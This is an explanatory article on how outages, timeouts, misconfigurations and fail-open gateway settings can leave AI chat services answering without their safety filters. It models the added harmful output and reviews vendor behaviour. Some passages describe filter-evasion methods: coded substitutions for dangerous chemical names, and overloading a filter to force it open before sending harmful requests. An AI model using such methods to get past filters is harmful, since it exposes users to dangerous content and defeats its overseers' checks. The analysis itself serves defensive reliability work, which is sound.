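# Whether harmful AI output becomes more likely when infrastructure failures disable safety filters

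## Safety filters and the systems they run on

A safety filter is a classifier or set of rules, separate from an AI model, that screens and can block both what users send to the model and what it sends back. Companies that build chat assistants on large language models (programs that generate text in answer to a prompt) use filters against hate speech, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm, instructions for violence and attempts to bypass the model's rules. These filters depend on servers, networks, gateways, quotas and configuration, which can fail while the model keeps answering. Unscreened text may then reach users. If the whole service stops instead, no harmful output reaches users, but people with ordinary questions also lose access.

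How much infrastructure failures raise the risk of harmful output depends first on where the safety filter is in the system and what it needs to work.

### One request from question to answer

Suppose a retailer runs a chat assistant, and one evening a user asks it how to make a poisonous gas at home.

The message first reaches a gateway, which is software between an application and one or more model providers that routes requests and often calls the filter. The gateway needs network connections to the application, the model and the filter, with an address and valid credentials for each. It must also be configured with which filter to call and how long to wait for a reply. Agentgateway's *Azure AI Content Safety* describes a gateway that calls a filter in Microsoft's cloud to screen models that may run there, with another cloud provider or on a company's own premises. A message may therefore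 have to cross between two companies' networks before it reaches the model.

The input filter comes next and checks the question before the model receives it. Some filters apply fixed rules, but many are language models themselves. Cloudflare's gateway, for example, uses Llama Guard 3 8B, a classifier from Meta with eight billion parameters. Such a filter needs accelerators (the specialised chips that run neural networks), enough remaining quota, and a working copy in the region that handles the request. Filters can also depend on permissions and settings. According to Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, customers who want Google's filter, Model Armor, to screen their traffic have to give a service account the right role, turn on the filter's programming interface and set screening rules, either once for a whole project or in a stored template that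 they name in each request.

When all of this is in place the check is quick. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model of the size that companies use for screening on a current NVIDIA processor, and put a short verdict at about 27 milliseconds for a single user. (They are developing a rival chip for this work, and regard 27 milliseconds as slow.)

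If the input filter passes the question, it goes to the model, which needs accelerators and a quota of its own. The model's built-in refusals, its trained tendency to decline harmful requests, need no separate service. It may well decline a question as blunt as this one. But safety training is "a tendency, not a guarantee", as Manohararajah and Thangarasa put it, and they cite work from 2025 in which fairly simple attacks, adapted to each target, got past a dozen leading models of the time in every case.

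If a cleverly worded question gets the model to start writing harmful instructions, the output filter is the last safeguard before the user sees them. Most chat services stream their answers, sending each piece as the model produces it, so the filter has to keep pace throughout the answer. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in which the service holds back each piece until the scan finishes. The filter often needs to see the question as well as the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, reports that attackers could get a model to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words, which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that couldn't see the question. The replacement described in the paper checks the prompt first, then checks the answer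 in batches alongside the prompt.

Agents, which are models that can operate other software, add more points where a safety filter can run, and so more points where it can fail to return a verdict. Microsoft offers four such points for agents on its Foundry platform: the user's input, the agent's proposed tool call, the tool's response, and the final output.

A monitor behind the filters reviews traffic during or after delivery and raises alarms, but does not hold the answer back. It needs a copy of the traffic, capacity to process it, and a person or program that will act on an alarm. The same classifier can serve as a filter or a monitor, depending on whether the gateway waits for its result. A check that runs in parallel with delivery may return its result after the user has read the text.

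The last part is the log, which records requests, verdicts and errors. It needs storage, and someone has to turn it on. Google's customers, for example, must enable logging before they can see what the filter found. A missing log causes no immediate harm, but without it nobody can count the unscreened answers afterwards.

### Which protections can vanish on their own

The built-in refusals are part of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Every copy of the model must load these weights before it can produce any text, so any server that can produce an answer has also loaded the refusals. If that server crashes, it can neither answer nor refuse. A power cut or network fault therefore can't remove the refusals and leave the model running.

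A separate filter has its own servers, address and quota, and the model can generate text without it. Only the code that waits for the filter's result before passing the message on, usually in the gateway, links the two. Without the filter, the only remaining safeguard is what the model learned in training. Google's table of possible configurations describes this state for requests where the customer has set up neither of two kinds of filter: "Only baseline model behaviors are active."

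Some newer designs combine a filter that depends on the model's own computation with one that runs separately. Anthropic screens all traffic with a probe, a very small classifier that reads Claude's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it writes. When the probe flags an exchange, the system escalates it to a more powerful classifier. Anthropic estimates that the arrangement adds about 1% to the computation required. Since the probe reuses work the model has already done, a fault that removed the probe would often stop the model too. But part of the second stage is an external classifier, which can in principle become unavailable like any other service. *SoK* (2025) tries to classify protections across the whole field by whether they act before, while or after the model runs, but for outages it matters more which machine a protection runs on.

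Much of the industry also cannot run probes, because a probe needs access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not have. The retailer in the example can choose a model with strong refusals and use whatever screening the model's provider runs, but any protection the retailer adds itself will be a separate service or a set of rules in its own software.

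### How a fault reaches the filter

The engineering blog post tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* (2026) argues that most teams run a second machine-learning system in production without admitting it, and it names several ways in which that system stops answering. Together with the cases that gateway makers provide for in their documentation, they come to six routes:

- Outage: the filter's servers run out of memory and crash, and every call to them returns an error.
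- Timeout under load: a sale triples the retailer's traffic, messages queue at the filter, and verdicts arrive after the gateway has stopped waiting (MuleSoft's gateway waits five seconds by default).
- Unreadable verdict: the filter replies with a word where the gateway expects a number between 0 and 1, and the gateway cannot use it.
- Exhausted quota: by evening the retailer has used up its allowance of filter calls, and the filter's provider rejects the rest.
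- Bad configuration or update: an engineer gives an agent a new set of screening rules that omits tool calls, and from then on nothing scans them.
- Rerouting: the usual region fails, and the gateway sends traffic to another region, or to a backup model, where nobody has set up the filter.

Heavy traffic may make the filter time out before the model fails. Teams usually give the filter only a fraction of the model's computing capacity, according to a post on tianpan.co, so the filter saturates first in a traffic spike. The post offers no measurements, and a team can find the weakness in advance by testing its service under load with the filter switched on.

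The routes also differ in whether they produce an error. A crash, a timeout, an unreadable verdict or a rejected call produces an error that the gateway can record and act on. Bad configuration or rerouting may produce no error, because the gateway never called the filter. Engineers call this a silent failure. The service still reports success, so ordinary monitoring does not detect the problem. Filter updates can also be silent. Providers of hosted filters release new versions on their own schedule, and a new version can block more or less than the old one without any change in the customer's code.

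### What happens to the request when no verdict comes

If the safety filter times out while checking a message about poisonous gas, the gateway can either let the message through unchecked or block it.

When a safety filter cannot return a result, the gateway can fail open or fail closed. If it fails open, it lets traffic through unscreened. A harmful request then reaches the model, which may refuse it. If the model does not refuse and the output filter is also down, the harmful answer reaches the user. If the gateway fails closed, it blocks traffic, and every user gets an error message, including customers with harmless requests such as tracking a parcel. A service that fails closed works only when the model and the filter are both up, so it is down more often than either of them.

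For every service with a filter, someone has chosen whether it fails open or fails closed, though not always knowingly. According to tianpan.co, the choice often results from error-handling code that a programmer wrote for another purpose. Code that logs the error and continues fails open, while code that turns any error into a refusal fails closed. A single service can also do both. Fiddler, which sells a filter, has separate settings for when the gateway cannot reach the filter and when the filter responds but its internal check fails. By default, one of these settings fails open and the other fails closed.

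Engineers can also build the choice into the structure of a system. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots that take orders from a language model, puts the check on the only route to the robot's actuators, so no unchecked command can reach them if the checking software crashes. This can make the robot less available when the checking software, the clock or the network is down, so the design keeps a few emergency actions, such as stopping, under a separate policy.

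Neither the fail-open nor the fail-closed setting helps with a degraded filter, one that still answers but catches less, answers late or covers only part of the traffic. For example, LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* explains that the gateway software normally sends an outside filter the conversation together with the model's answer, but sends the answer alone when it cannot read the conversation. If the recipe reaches the filter that way, written in the coded language that Cunningham and colleagues describe, the filter may well pass it. The gateway has received a valid verdict on time, so neither setting is triggered and the service looks healthy.

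The size of an outage is therefore a poor guide to its danger. A total outage stops the model too, so the service produces no harmful text. In a partial outage that stops only the filter, the model keeps answering, and if the gateway fails open, its output reaches users unchecked. The worst outage for harmful output can thus be one that customers don't notice.

A developer's post in *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reproduces a GPT-4 reply time-stamped January 2024 that contains both an answer of 1,192 tokens (word fragments) and the error message "The contents are not filtered". A program that checked only whether an answer had come back would have missed the error. The thread does not establish that a server had failed. One participant got rid of the error by removing a tool call from the request, which suggests that the form of the request contributed to it.

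### Losing the monitor

A monitor can fail in the same ways as a filter, but because it doesn't block answers, its failure doesn't immediately let more of them through. If the filters still work, they block the gas recipe as before.

When the monitor fails, the company no longer notices a user who spends the night trying one phrasing after another, and does not suspend the account. If the monitor was also the system that would have reported a drop in blocked messages, a filter that fails open can stay broken for longer. A monitoring failure therefore increases harmful output, but with a delay, because it lets other failures last longer and lets persistent users keep trying. The risk is greater when the filter and the monitor depend on the same servers or credentials, since one fault can then disable both, which reliability engineers call a common-cause failure.

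### Harmful output compared with what

*No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) offers a usable measure of how likely harmful output is. It calls this residual risk, the probability that the model generates harmful content and the filter then accepts it. If a partial outage disables the filter and the gateway fails open, all output passes, so residual risk rises to the rate at which the model produces harmful content. The outage adds little risk if built-in refusals keep that rate very low for the traffic in question, but it may add a great deal if many users are trying to get past the refusals.

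The natural comparison for an outage is the same service handling the same traffic with a working filter, which still lets some harmful output through. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports a test in which Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of acceptable items. At that recall (the share of harmful items a filter catches), 15 of every 100 harmful items get through a working filter, and an outage lets through the other 85. On a second test, built from instructions that attackers plant in material an agent reads, the same classifier caught only 54%. An outage therefore adds more harmful output when the filter's recall is higher. A service that fails closed needs a second comparison, because its harmful output falls during the failure while legitimate requests go unanswered.

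The period over which harmful output is measured matters because a partial outage may last only minutes. Harmful output could rise steeply in that time and barely change the yearly average. Someone deciding whether to let a teenager use the service tonight would want a short-term rate, while someone comparing two designs over a year would want the yearly average.

All of these figures count harmful outputs, not the harm that results from them. A user who receives the gas recipe may be a tester, may not believe it, or may have found the same thing in a library, while another user may follow it. Filter logs don't record which of these is the case. Harmful output leads to harm most directly with agents, where the output can be an instruction to another program to send a payment or delete a file, and the program carries it out before anyone has read it.

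## How much harmful output a filter outage adds in theory

Suppose the retailer's chat assistant handles 10 million requests a year, and one in 10,000 of them would lead to harmful output without a filter. That rate already accounts for the model's built-in refusals. All the retailer's numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

### The formula, one term at a time

If the assistant receives N requests a year and a share q of them would yield harmful output, then without a filter it produces N × q harmful outputs, or 1,000 a year.

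A filter with recall r catches a share r of harmful outputs and misses the remaining 1−r. If the filter never fails, N × q × (1−r) harmful outputs reach users, which is 50 a year at a recall of 95%.

Now let the filter fail from time to time while the model keeps answering, and call the share of requests that meet a dead filter u. The filter still screens the remaining 1−u, and its ordinary misses among those come to N × q × (1−u)(1−r). For requests without a verdict, everything depends on the gateway. Call the share of them that it lets through o. A gateway that always fails open has an o of 1, a gateway that always fails closed has an o of 0, and a service that handles some errors one way and some the other falls in between. These requests add N × q × u × o, so the total is:

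Harmful outputs = N × q × [(1−u)(1−r) + u × o]

If the filter is down for 0.1% of the retailer's requests, or 10,000 in the year, and the gateway fails open, those requests go through unfiltered. One in 10,000 would yield harmful output, so the outage lets through one harmful answer. The filter misses another 49.95 among the remaining requests. The total rises from 50 to about 51, which hardly anyone would notice in the yearly figures.

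With a much better filter that has 99.9% recall, the total without outages is 1 harmful answer. The same outage again adds one, which doubles the total to about 2.

| Recall | Harmful outputs a year if the filter never fails | If 0.1% of requests go unscreened | Rate during the outage against the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 150 | 151 | 7 times |
| 95% | 50 | 51 | 20 times |
| 99% | 10 | 11 | 100 times |
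| 99.9% | 1 | 2 | 1,000 times |

Outages therefore matter more the better the filter is. As a rule of thumb, an outage doubles the yearly total when the share of unscreened requests is about as large as the filter's miss rate. Outages also set a minimum level of harmful output that lowering the miss rate can't reduce. With a perfect filter and the same 0.1% of requests unscreened, the retailer would still let out one harmful answer a year. Only a more reliable filter or a different gateway setting could prevent it.

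If the gateway fails closed, the outage lowers the total from 50 to 49.95, because the gateway also blocks any harmful requests the filter would have missed. But 10,000 people get an error message, and 9,999 of them had asked for nothing harmful. Whether failing closed is better depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

u is the share of requests that go unscreened, not the share of time the filter is down. A filter that fails only at peak hours, when traffic is double the average, may be down for 0.05% of the year but leave 0.1% of requests unscreened. A faulty update at four in the morning, when traffic is low, affects a smaller share of requests than of time.

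### The average and the rate inside the outage

If traffic is even, an outage that affects 0.1% of a year's traffic lasts a little under nine hours. With a recall of 95%, one request in 200,000 normally ends in harmful output that reaches the user. During the outage, the rate is one in 10,000, or 20 times the normal rate. With a recall of 99.9%, the normal rate is one in 10 million, and the outage multiplies it by 1,000. In general, when the gateway fails open, the outage multiplies the normal rate by 1/(1−r), where r is the recall.

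This multiplier applies to each request, so it is the same for a ten-minute outage as for a nine-hour one, though the longer outage exposes more people. The retailer could correctly report that the outage raised the year's harmful output by 2%, even though a teenager who used the assistant that evening faced 20 times the usual risk.

The retailer's outage would produce one harmful output on average, but if harmful requests arrive independently, about 37% of such outages would produce none. An outage without harmful output is therefore weak evidence that the assistant doesn't need its filter.

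Nuclear engineers also distinguish the long-run average risk from the risk of a particular event. Kelly, Shen and colleagues (2010), in *Common-Cause Failure Treatment in Event Assessment*, describe a method for estimating how serious an event was by entering the observed failures and outages into the plant's risk model. A company could do the same after a filter outage, using its traffic from those hours instead of the yearly average.

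### If harmful demand rises during the outage

The calculation so far assumes that harmful requests are as common during an outage as at any other time, but they may be more common. Users who discover that a previously blocked question now gets an answer can tell others, and people whom the filter blocked earlier can try again. An attacker might also cause the outage by sending so much traffic that the filter times out, then send harmful requests.

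Suppose harmful demand rises fiftyfold while the filter is down, so that one request in 200 would yield harmful output instead of one in 10,000. The 10,000 unscreened requests then produce 50 harmful outputs instead of one. The year's total rises from 50 to about 100 if the filter's recall is 95%, and from 1 to about 51 if its recall is 99.9%.

Some of this might have happened anyway. If the surge had a separate cause, such as a new trick for getting past the model's refusals that spread that evening, a working filter would still have let through 5% of the surge's 50 harmful outputs. The fair comparison is then about 52 harmful outputs with a working filter against 100 during the outage. If the outage itself attracted the requests, the comparison is 50 against 100.

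The multiplier of fifty is arbitrary, and the true one could be close to 1, particularly for a short outage that nobody outside the company notices. But the example shows how much the basic formula's reassuring result, 51 instead of 50, depends on the assumption that demand stays steady.

### Total outages and degraded filters

An outage that takes down both the filter and the model adds nothing to the total, because u counts only requests that the model answers. Suppose the retailer's filter is down for 0.3% of requests, and the model is also down for two thirds of those. Then u is 0.1% and the total is about 51, as before. If the model were down every time the filter was, u would be zero, and the total would fall slightly below 50 because the assistant would answer fewer requests.

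A total outage can still become a partial one during recovery if the model's servers restart before the filter's and the gateway fails open in the meantime.

A degraded filter fits the formula less neatly because it still works in part. One way to include it is to use a lower recall for the affected requests. If the retailer's filter falls from 95% to 75% recall on 1% of requests, it misses 2.5 harmful outputs in those requests instead of 0.5. That adds two harmful outputs in the year, about twice as many as a complete failure on 0.1% of requests.

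A filter that works slightly worse for a long time can therefore let through more harmful output than one that fails completely for a short time, and the problem is harder to notice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) observes that generative systems under heavy load tend to degrade silently, for example by switching to a smaller model, "so that an availability incident looks like a quality incident". Filters built on language models could plausibly degrade in the same way.

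### One fault that disables two protections

Services often use more than one protection, hoping that one will still work when another is down. Suppose the retailer has an input filter and an output filter, each is down 0.1% of the time, and either alone would stop the harmful answers in question. If the two fail independently, both are down at the same time for 0.1% of 0.1% of the time, or one millionth of the time.

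Independence is a strong assumption. Since the 1970s, reliability engineers have studied cases where it doesn't hold, mostly for nuclear plants, and their most common tool is the beta-factor model. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* credits K. N. Fleming with introducing the model in 1975. It splits each component's failure rate into an independent part and a part due to causes shared with the other components. β is the shared part as a fraction of the whole rate.

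If 10% of the filters' failures are shared, then shared faults take out both filters for 10% of 0.1% of the time, or one in 10,000. The independent failures also coincide now and then (0.09% of 0.09% of the time), but that adds less than one in a million. The result is about 100 times worse than under independence, and nearly all of it comes from the shared part. (The calculation assumes that shared failures last as long as the others.)

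| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Both filters down, per million requests |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 6 |
| 5% | 51 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 30% | 300 |

Engineers use the values of β in the table for industrial equipment. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, the international safety standard IEC 61508 has a 37-question checklist that gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers that make safety decisions, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for parts such as valves. An older checklist, published by Humphreys in 1987, goes up to 30% for a design with the worst score on every item. Ten per cent is therefore high by industrial standards but not extreme. No one knows whether AI filters resemble valves in this respect.

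The same lecture gives a fuller version for faults that nobody notices until the next test, which is the position of a filter that fails silently. With λ for the failure rate of each filter and τ for the time between tests, both are down for this share of the time:

[(1−β) × λ × τ]² / 3 + β × λ × τ / 2

The first term covers independent failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers shared failures. Shared failures begin on average halfway between two tests, so they last for half the interval. For filters that are each down 0.1% of the time, with a β of 10%, the sum is again about one in 10,000. The formula also implies that testing both filters twice as often halves the time that a silent shared fault goes unnoticed.

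A third filter would barely reduce the risk under the beta-factor model. The model assumes that a common cause disables every filter, so the chance that all are down together stays at about one in 10,000 however many the retailer adds. If three filters were independent, they would all be down only one time in a billion. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) illustrates the same effect with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion cases if they are independent, but in 10% of cases if they are perfectly correlated. The paper is about methods for keeping advanced AI under control, not server outages, but the same arithmetic applies.

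Assuming that a common cause disables every filter can overstate the risk. A fault may take out only two filters of three, and according to a report by the NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, uncertainties in the models can overstate the potential for common-cause failure. The model can also give impossible results when components differ greatly. For unequal components, engineers put the geometric mean of the two failure rates into the formula. If one filter is down 0.001% of the time and the other 10%, the mean is 0.1%, and a β of 10% would have both down one time in 10,000. They can't both be down that often, because the better filter is down only one time in 100,000.

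A shared cause also means that when one filter fails, the other is more likely to be down. If failures are independent, the chance that the output filter is down when the input filter is down remains 0.1%, but with a β of 10% it is about 10%. Another NRC report describes how analysts who find a deficiency at a plant raise the probability of common-cause failure for the other components it may have affected. In the NRC's experience, this is often a substantial part of the risk.

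### Sharing a region, a gateway or a base model

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which is the feature that several components have in common and that exposes them to that cause. Their examples of coupling factors include a shared location, interface, software, staff and procedures. AI services have equivalents of all of these.

If both of the retailer's filters run in one region and the model runs in another, a network fault in the filters' region disables both filters but leaves the model running. If the model runs in the same region as the filters, the fault stops the model too, and no harmful output appears. A fault that disables both filters can therefore add harmful output only if the model keeps running, so β should count only faults that leave it running.

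The same test applies to a gateway. If the gateway crashes, no request reaches the model, but if it keeps running with an expired credential for the filter provider or a configuration that skips the filter calls, both filters stop working at once. The retailer knows about this dependency, so it can give the gateway fault its own term in the calculation. Engineers call this explicit modelling, and use β for the shared causes that they can't list or have no data for.

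If the two filters are copies of one classifier, running them on separate servers protects them from a broken machine but not from a faulty update that goes to both. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the model to this problem in digital control systems and stresses the need to find which software attributes would make redundant copies fail together.

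One failure can also cause another without any shared fault. Zio (2025), in a lecture on dependent failures, calls this a cascading failure. When components share a load and one fails, the extra load makes the rest more likely to fail. For example, if one region's filter goes down and its traffic moves to the next region, the filter there may begin to time out.

### Filters that are up but miss the same things

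Two filters built on the same base model can also pass the same harmful answer even when both are running, because they learned to process text in the same way. In the outage calculation, r must therefore be the combined recall of all the filters.

Darapaneni and colleagues work through an example with invented rates. A model refuses 60% of direct attempts to override its instructions, an input classifier stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. If the three are independent, 40% × 30% × 50%, or 6%, of attempts succeed. Without the input classifier, 20% would succeed, and without either filter, 40%. But the same classifier stops only 5% of attacks hidden in documents the assistant reads, so its failure would hardly change their success rate. A careful calculation would therefore use separate values of q and r for each type of harm.

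The book also describes cases where this multiplication is inaccurate. Layers from the same model family tend to fail on the same input, and two classifiers that can't parse Telugu in Latin script will both miss harmful text written that way.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the effect for gates that check the actions an AI agent proposes. The test set contained 560 actions that a gate ought to block. Two language-model judges each missed 10.5% of these actions, and 5.2% were missed by both. If the judges' errors had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1%. A layer of fixed rules missed 13.4% by itself but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

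Based on these figures, an outage of one judge in the pair of judges would double the miss rate, from 5.2% to 10.5%. An outage of the judge in the pair of judge and rules would raise the miss rate about tenfold, from 1.3% to 13.4%. The increase is smaller for the pair of judges only because the second judge was adding so little. The earlier point about good filters therefore also applies to combinations of filters.

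Yang did not test attackers who adapted to the gates, and someone who knows the fixed rules can write an action that none of them matches. The rules missed 53% on the cloud-systems part of the test set, which they did not target. Yang found no link between the rules' errors and the judges' errors but did not establish that the errors are independent.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), an analysis of what happens when AI models write, defend and test the same software, cites a comparison of many pairs of models in which more capable models made more correlated errors. If the same holds for filters, a company that upgrades both its filters to stronger models may gain less than it would expect from their separate test scores.

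### Which inputs are unknown for real services

A provider knows N from its own traffic records. It can find o in its gateway's settings and error-handling code, though it is better to check what the gateway actually does. Recall is harder to determine because it varies between test sets, as it did for Llama Guard 3 8B, and a published test set is not the provider's own traffic.

To measure u, the provider has to match every delivered answer with a filter verdict, because error counts miss silent failures. The change in harmful demand during an outage is even harder to measure, because someone must review the unscreened traffic afterwards, and the provider may not have kept it.

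Engineers estimate β from expert judgement, checklists or operating data. The nuclear industry has pooled its data on common-cause failures in an international project since 1994, but there seems to be no counterpart for AI filters. Even in established industries, the estimates are uncertain. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many questions in the IEC 61508 checklist are ambiguous and its scores look arbitrary.

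The provider doesn't need the remaining variable, q, to calculate the proportional increase, because N and q cancel out. With steady demand, the total harmful output with outages is (1−u) + u × o / (1−r) times the total without them. But the number of additional harmful outputs is proportional to q. The retailer's outages add about one harmful answer a century if one request in a million would yield harmful output, and almost a hundred a year if one in a hundred would.

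## What providers say their filters do when they fail

Several companies that sell filters or gateways document what their products do when filtering fails, so the retailer can look up one term of the formula, o, the share of requests that go through without a verdict. Microsoft's filter lets the answer through, and Google's does so for some faults, while gateways from MuleSoft and API7 block by default.

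### Microsoft lets the answer through and marks it

Companies can run OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud through Azure OpenAI, where Microsoft screens prompts and answers with its own classifiers. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, as it stood in April 2026, a request "still completes without content filtering" if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time. The response has status 200, the web's standard code for success. It also contains an error object, a small block of data with the same message as the GPT-4 reply from January 2024, "The contents are not filtered".

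Microsoft's *Content filtering* had the same wording for the rule in October 2024, and Microsoft kept it in a November 2025 version. Microsoft's June 2026 overview of guardrails on its Foundry platform does not repeat or withdraw the rule.

An application that calls the service can receive four kinds of response:

| What happened | Status code | Stated reason the answer ended |
|---|---|---|
| The filter blocked the prompt | 400 | None, because there is no answer |
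| The filter blocked the answer | 200 | Content filter |
| The filter passed the answer | 200 | Normal end or length limit |
| The filter did not run | 200 | Normal end or length limit |

The last two rows are identical, so developers can distinguish the two cases only by the error object. Microsoft advises them to check every response for it. If the retailer's developers do this and discard any answer that contains the object, their assistant fails closed, even though Microsoft's service fails open. If they don't, customers see the unfiltered answer like any other. Microsoft describes no setting that would make Azure itself block the answer.

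An application can easily discard an answer that it receives in one piece, as in Microsoft's example. With streaming, the application may display the first part of the answer before it detects that the filter has stopped. Microsoft gives no example of that case.

*Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a January 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, describes a response like the one in Microsoft's example. The user was trying to block a Cantonese term for wrist-cutting that the standard filters had missed. A custom blocklist stopped prompts with the term, but when the model used it in an answer, the answer came back complete, with the message "The contents are not filtered". The input filter had returned a verdict in every category for the same request, so only the output filter had failed. The answer was harmless because the model had taken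 the word to mean clapping.

One user reported this, and nobody in the thread verified or diagnosed it. The word "always" in the title suggests a lasting configuration or software fault more than an overloaded server.

The post also shows that a developer could easily miss the error. It was in a field called content_filter_result, while a second field, content_filter_results, with an s, was empty. Microsoft's documentation named the first field in 2024 and 2025, but the April 2026 version names the second. A program that followed the newer version would have missed the error in the response that henry_coding101 received. Microsoft may have moved the error in the live service when it changed the documentation, so a careful developer would check both fields.

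### Google skips the check for some faults and reports others

Google's Agent Platform, through which companies use its Gemini models, can call Model Armor to screen prompts and answers. As of October 2026, Google Cloud lists three conditions in which the platform skips this step and carries on with the request:

- Model Armor isn't available in a region where the platform operates.
- Model Armor is temporarily unreachable.
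- An error occurs inside Model Armor.

Google warns that all three can "occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses".

Other faults do produce an error. If the customer has set Model Armor to block violations, the platform still reports permission and quota problems, so a retailer that used up its quota by evening would get an error. If the platform reroutes a request to a region where the customer's screening template doesn't exist, the request fails, but if the region doesn't have Model Armor, the request goes through unscreened.

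How much protection remains after a skipped check depends on the configuration. The Agent Platform has its own safety filters, separate from Model Armor. When a request names a Model Armor template, the platform does not apply its own filters, and requesting both returns an error. If Model Armor is then unreachable, the model's built-in refusals may be the only protection left. Google does not say this. It is an inference from the two rules together, and it would be wrong if the platform turned its own filters back on whenever it skipped Model Armor.

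When a customer uses project-wide rules (Google calls them floor settings) instead of a template, Model Armor and the platform's filters both check each request, and the stricter result applies. The platform's filters should therefore keep working if Model Armor fails. Templates give a customer finer control over each request, but project-wide rules probably leave more protection in an outage.

Google documents no setting that makes the platform block requests when it can't reach Model Armor, and no marker in the response to show that a check was skipped. A customer with logging on might notice that a screening result is missing from the logs. Customers could also call Model Armor directly and write their own error handling. Google tells them to make direct calls for PDFs and other documents, which the integration doesn't screen.

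Google chose the opposite default for its customer-service agent platform, which has a guardrail that uses a language model to check whether a user's input is safe. In documentation from June 2026, Google Cloud states that the guardrail blocks the conversation if that language model returns an error, unless the customer sets it to fail open. A custom policy has its own setting that applies instead of the general one, so a customer who writes one has to make this choice again.

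If a retailer ran one assistant on each Google platform, the same kind of fault could therefore block conversations on one and leave them unscreened on the other.

### Amazon's filter and the gateways that call it

Customers of Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service for running models from various companies, can apply its guardrails in two ways. They can attach a guardrail to a model request, so that Bedrock does the screening in the same call, or have their own software send text to the guardrail separately and act on the result.

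It is unclear what happens in the first arrangement when a scan fails. AWS's streaming guide, in a January 2026 draft for its European Sovereign Cloud, does not cover scans that end in an error or that AWS rejects because the customer has sent too many requests. The default mode holds text back until the scan finishes, which suggests that the service fails closed, but a time limit or an error handler could release the text anyway.

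In the second arrangement, the software that calls the guardrail determines what happens when the call fails. MuleSoft's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails Policy*, as it stood in September 2026, describes a gateway that rejects a request with status 503 (service unavailable) if the call to Bedrock fails or exceeds the time limit. Content that violates the rules gets a 403 instead, so developers can tell an outage from a violation. Customers can set the time limit from 1 to 30 seconds, and they can switch the gateway to fail open, which lets requests through when the check fails.

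MuleSoft also publishes a sample configuration for high availability, which switches the gateway to fail open and cuts the time limit from five seconds to three. Together, these changes mean that a verdict that takes four seconds, which would arrive in time under the default settings, arrives too late and the message goes through unmoderated.

MuleSoft lists response headers that give the reason for each rejection, but none that show when the gateway let a message through because Bedrock was down.

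API7's gateway, AISIX, can call Amazon's guardrails and several other outside filters. According to API7's *Guardrail Behavior* (2026), the gateway by default blocks traffic with status 422 if it can't get a verdict. For outside filters, customers can change this separately for prompts and answers. For example, a customer might let prompts through during an outage and rely on the output filter to catch anything harmful. API7's setup guide, *AWS Bedrock Guardrails* (2026), recommends failing closed "when strict enforcement is more important than availability". Its example sets a two-second time limit.

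Before version 0.11.0, AISIX failed open unless the customer turned that setting off. It now fails closed by default, so upgrading changed the behavior of open-source gateways whose configuration files omitted the setting. Customers of the paid edition saw no change, because that edition had always stored an explicit value.

An upgrade can also loosen protection. AISIX has built-in filters for keywords and personal data that don't depend on an outside service. Older versions didn't apply the fail-open setting to these filters. Newer versions apply it when the gateway can't read a message, so if a customer had already switched the setting on, unread messages can start getting through. API7 advises customers to review these settings before upgrading.

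Of the products here, AISIX keeps the most detailed record of unscreened traffic. When it lets a message through without a verdict, it increases a running count and logs the cause in that request's record. The label "lakera_timeout", for example, means that an outside filter answered too late. A company could use these records to estimate the share of its requests that went unscreened, one of the figures the retailer lacked.

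AISIX's record of bypasses has gaps, however. The gateway normally holds a streamed answer in a 256-kilobyte buffer while it waits for the filter. A customer can choose to release answers that exceed the buffer, and AISIX does not record those as bypasses. A request can also appear as both bypassed and blocked, for instance when the input filter fails open and the output filter then stops the answer. In that case the prompt reaches the model unscreened, but the user receives nothing harmful.

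### Text that arrives before its verdict

With some settings, users can read harmful text before the filter has checked it, even when nothing is broken. By default, Microsoft collects a streamed answer in chunks and screens each chunk before sending it. Customers can instead choose the Asynchronous Filter. The service then sends text as soon as the model produces it, and the filter checks it while the stream continues. If the filter finds a violation, the service stops the stream.

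Microsoft guarantees that the signal will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, or roughly 170 words of English, which is enough for a short set of instructions. In one of Microsoft's sample exchanges, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The filter recognises protected text and the service cuts the answer off, but only after sending the 991 characters that the verdict covers.

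Microsoft recommends that applications remove flagged text from the screen afterwards. This works only if the user hasn't yet read or copied it.

In October 2024, the asynchronous mode was a preview for customers whom Microsoft had approved to modify their filters. A copy of Microsoft's *Content streaming* from April 2026, on a third party's website, lists it as generally available to all customers, though whoever sets it up needs permission to change filtering policies. The copy also recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools.

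Developers switch to the asynchronous filter for speed. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the AI SDK programming toolkit, includes a fix from users whose text arrived slowly and in big chunks. They changed the filter setting from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter", which also changes what the filter can prevent.

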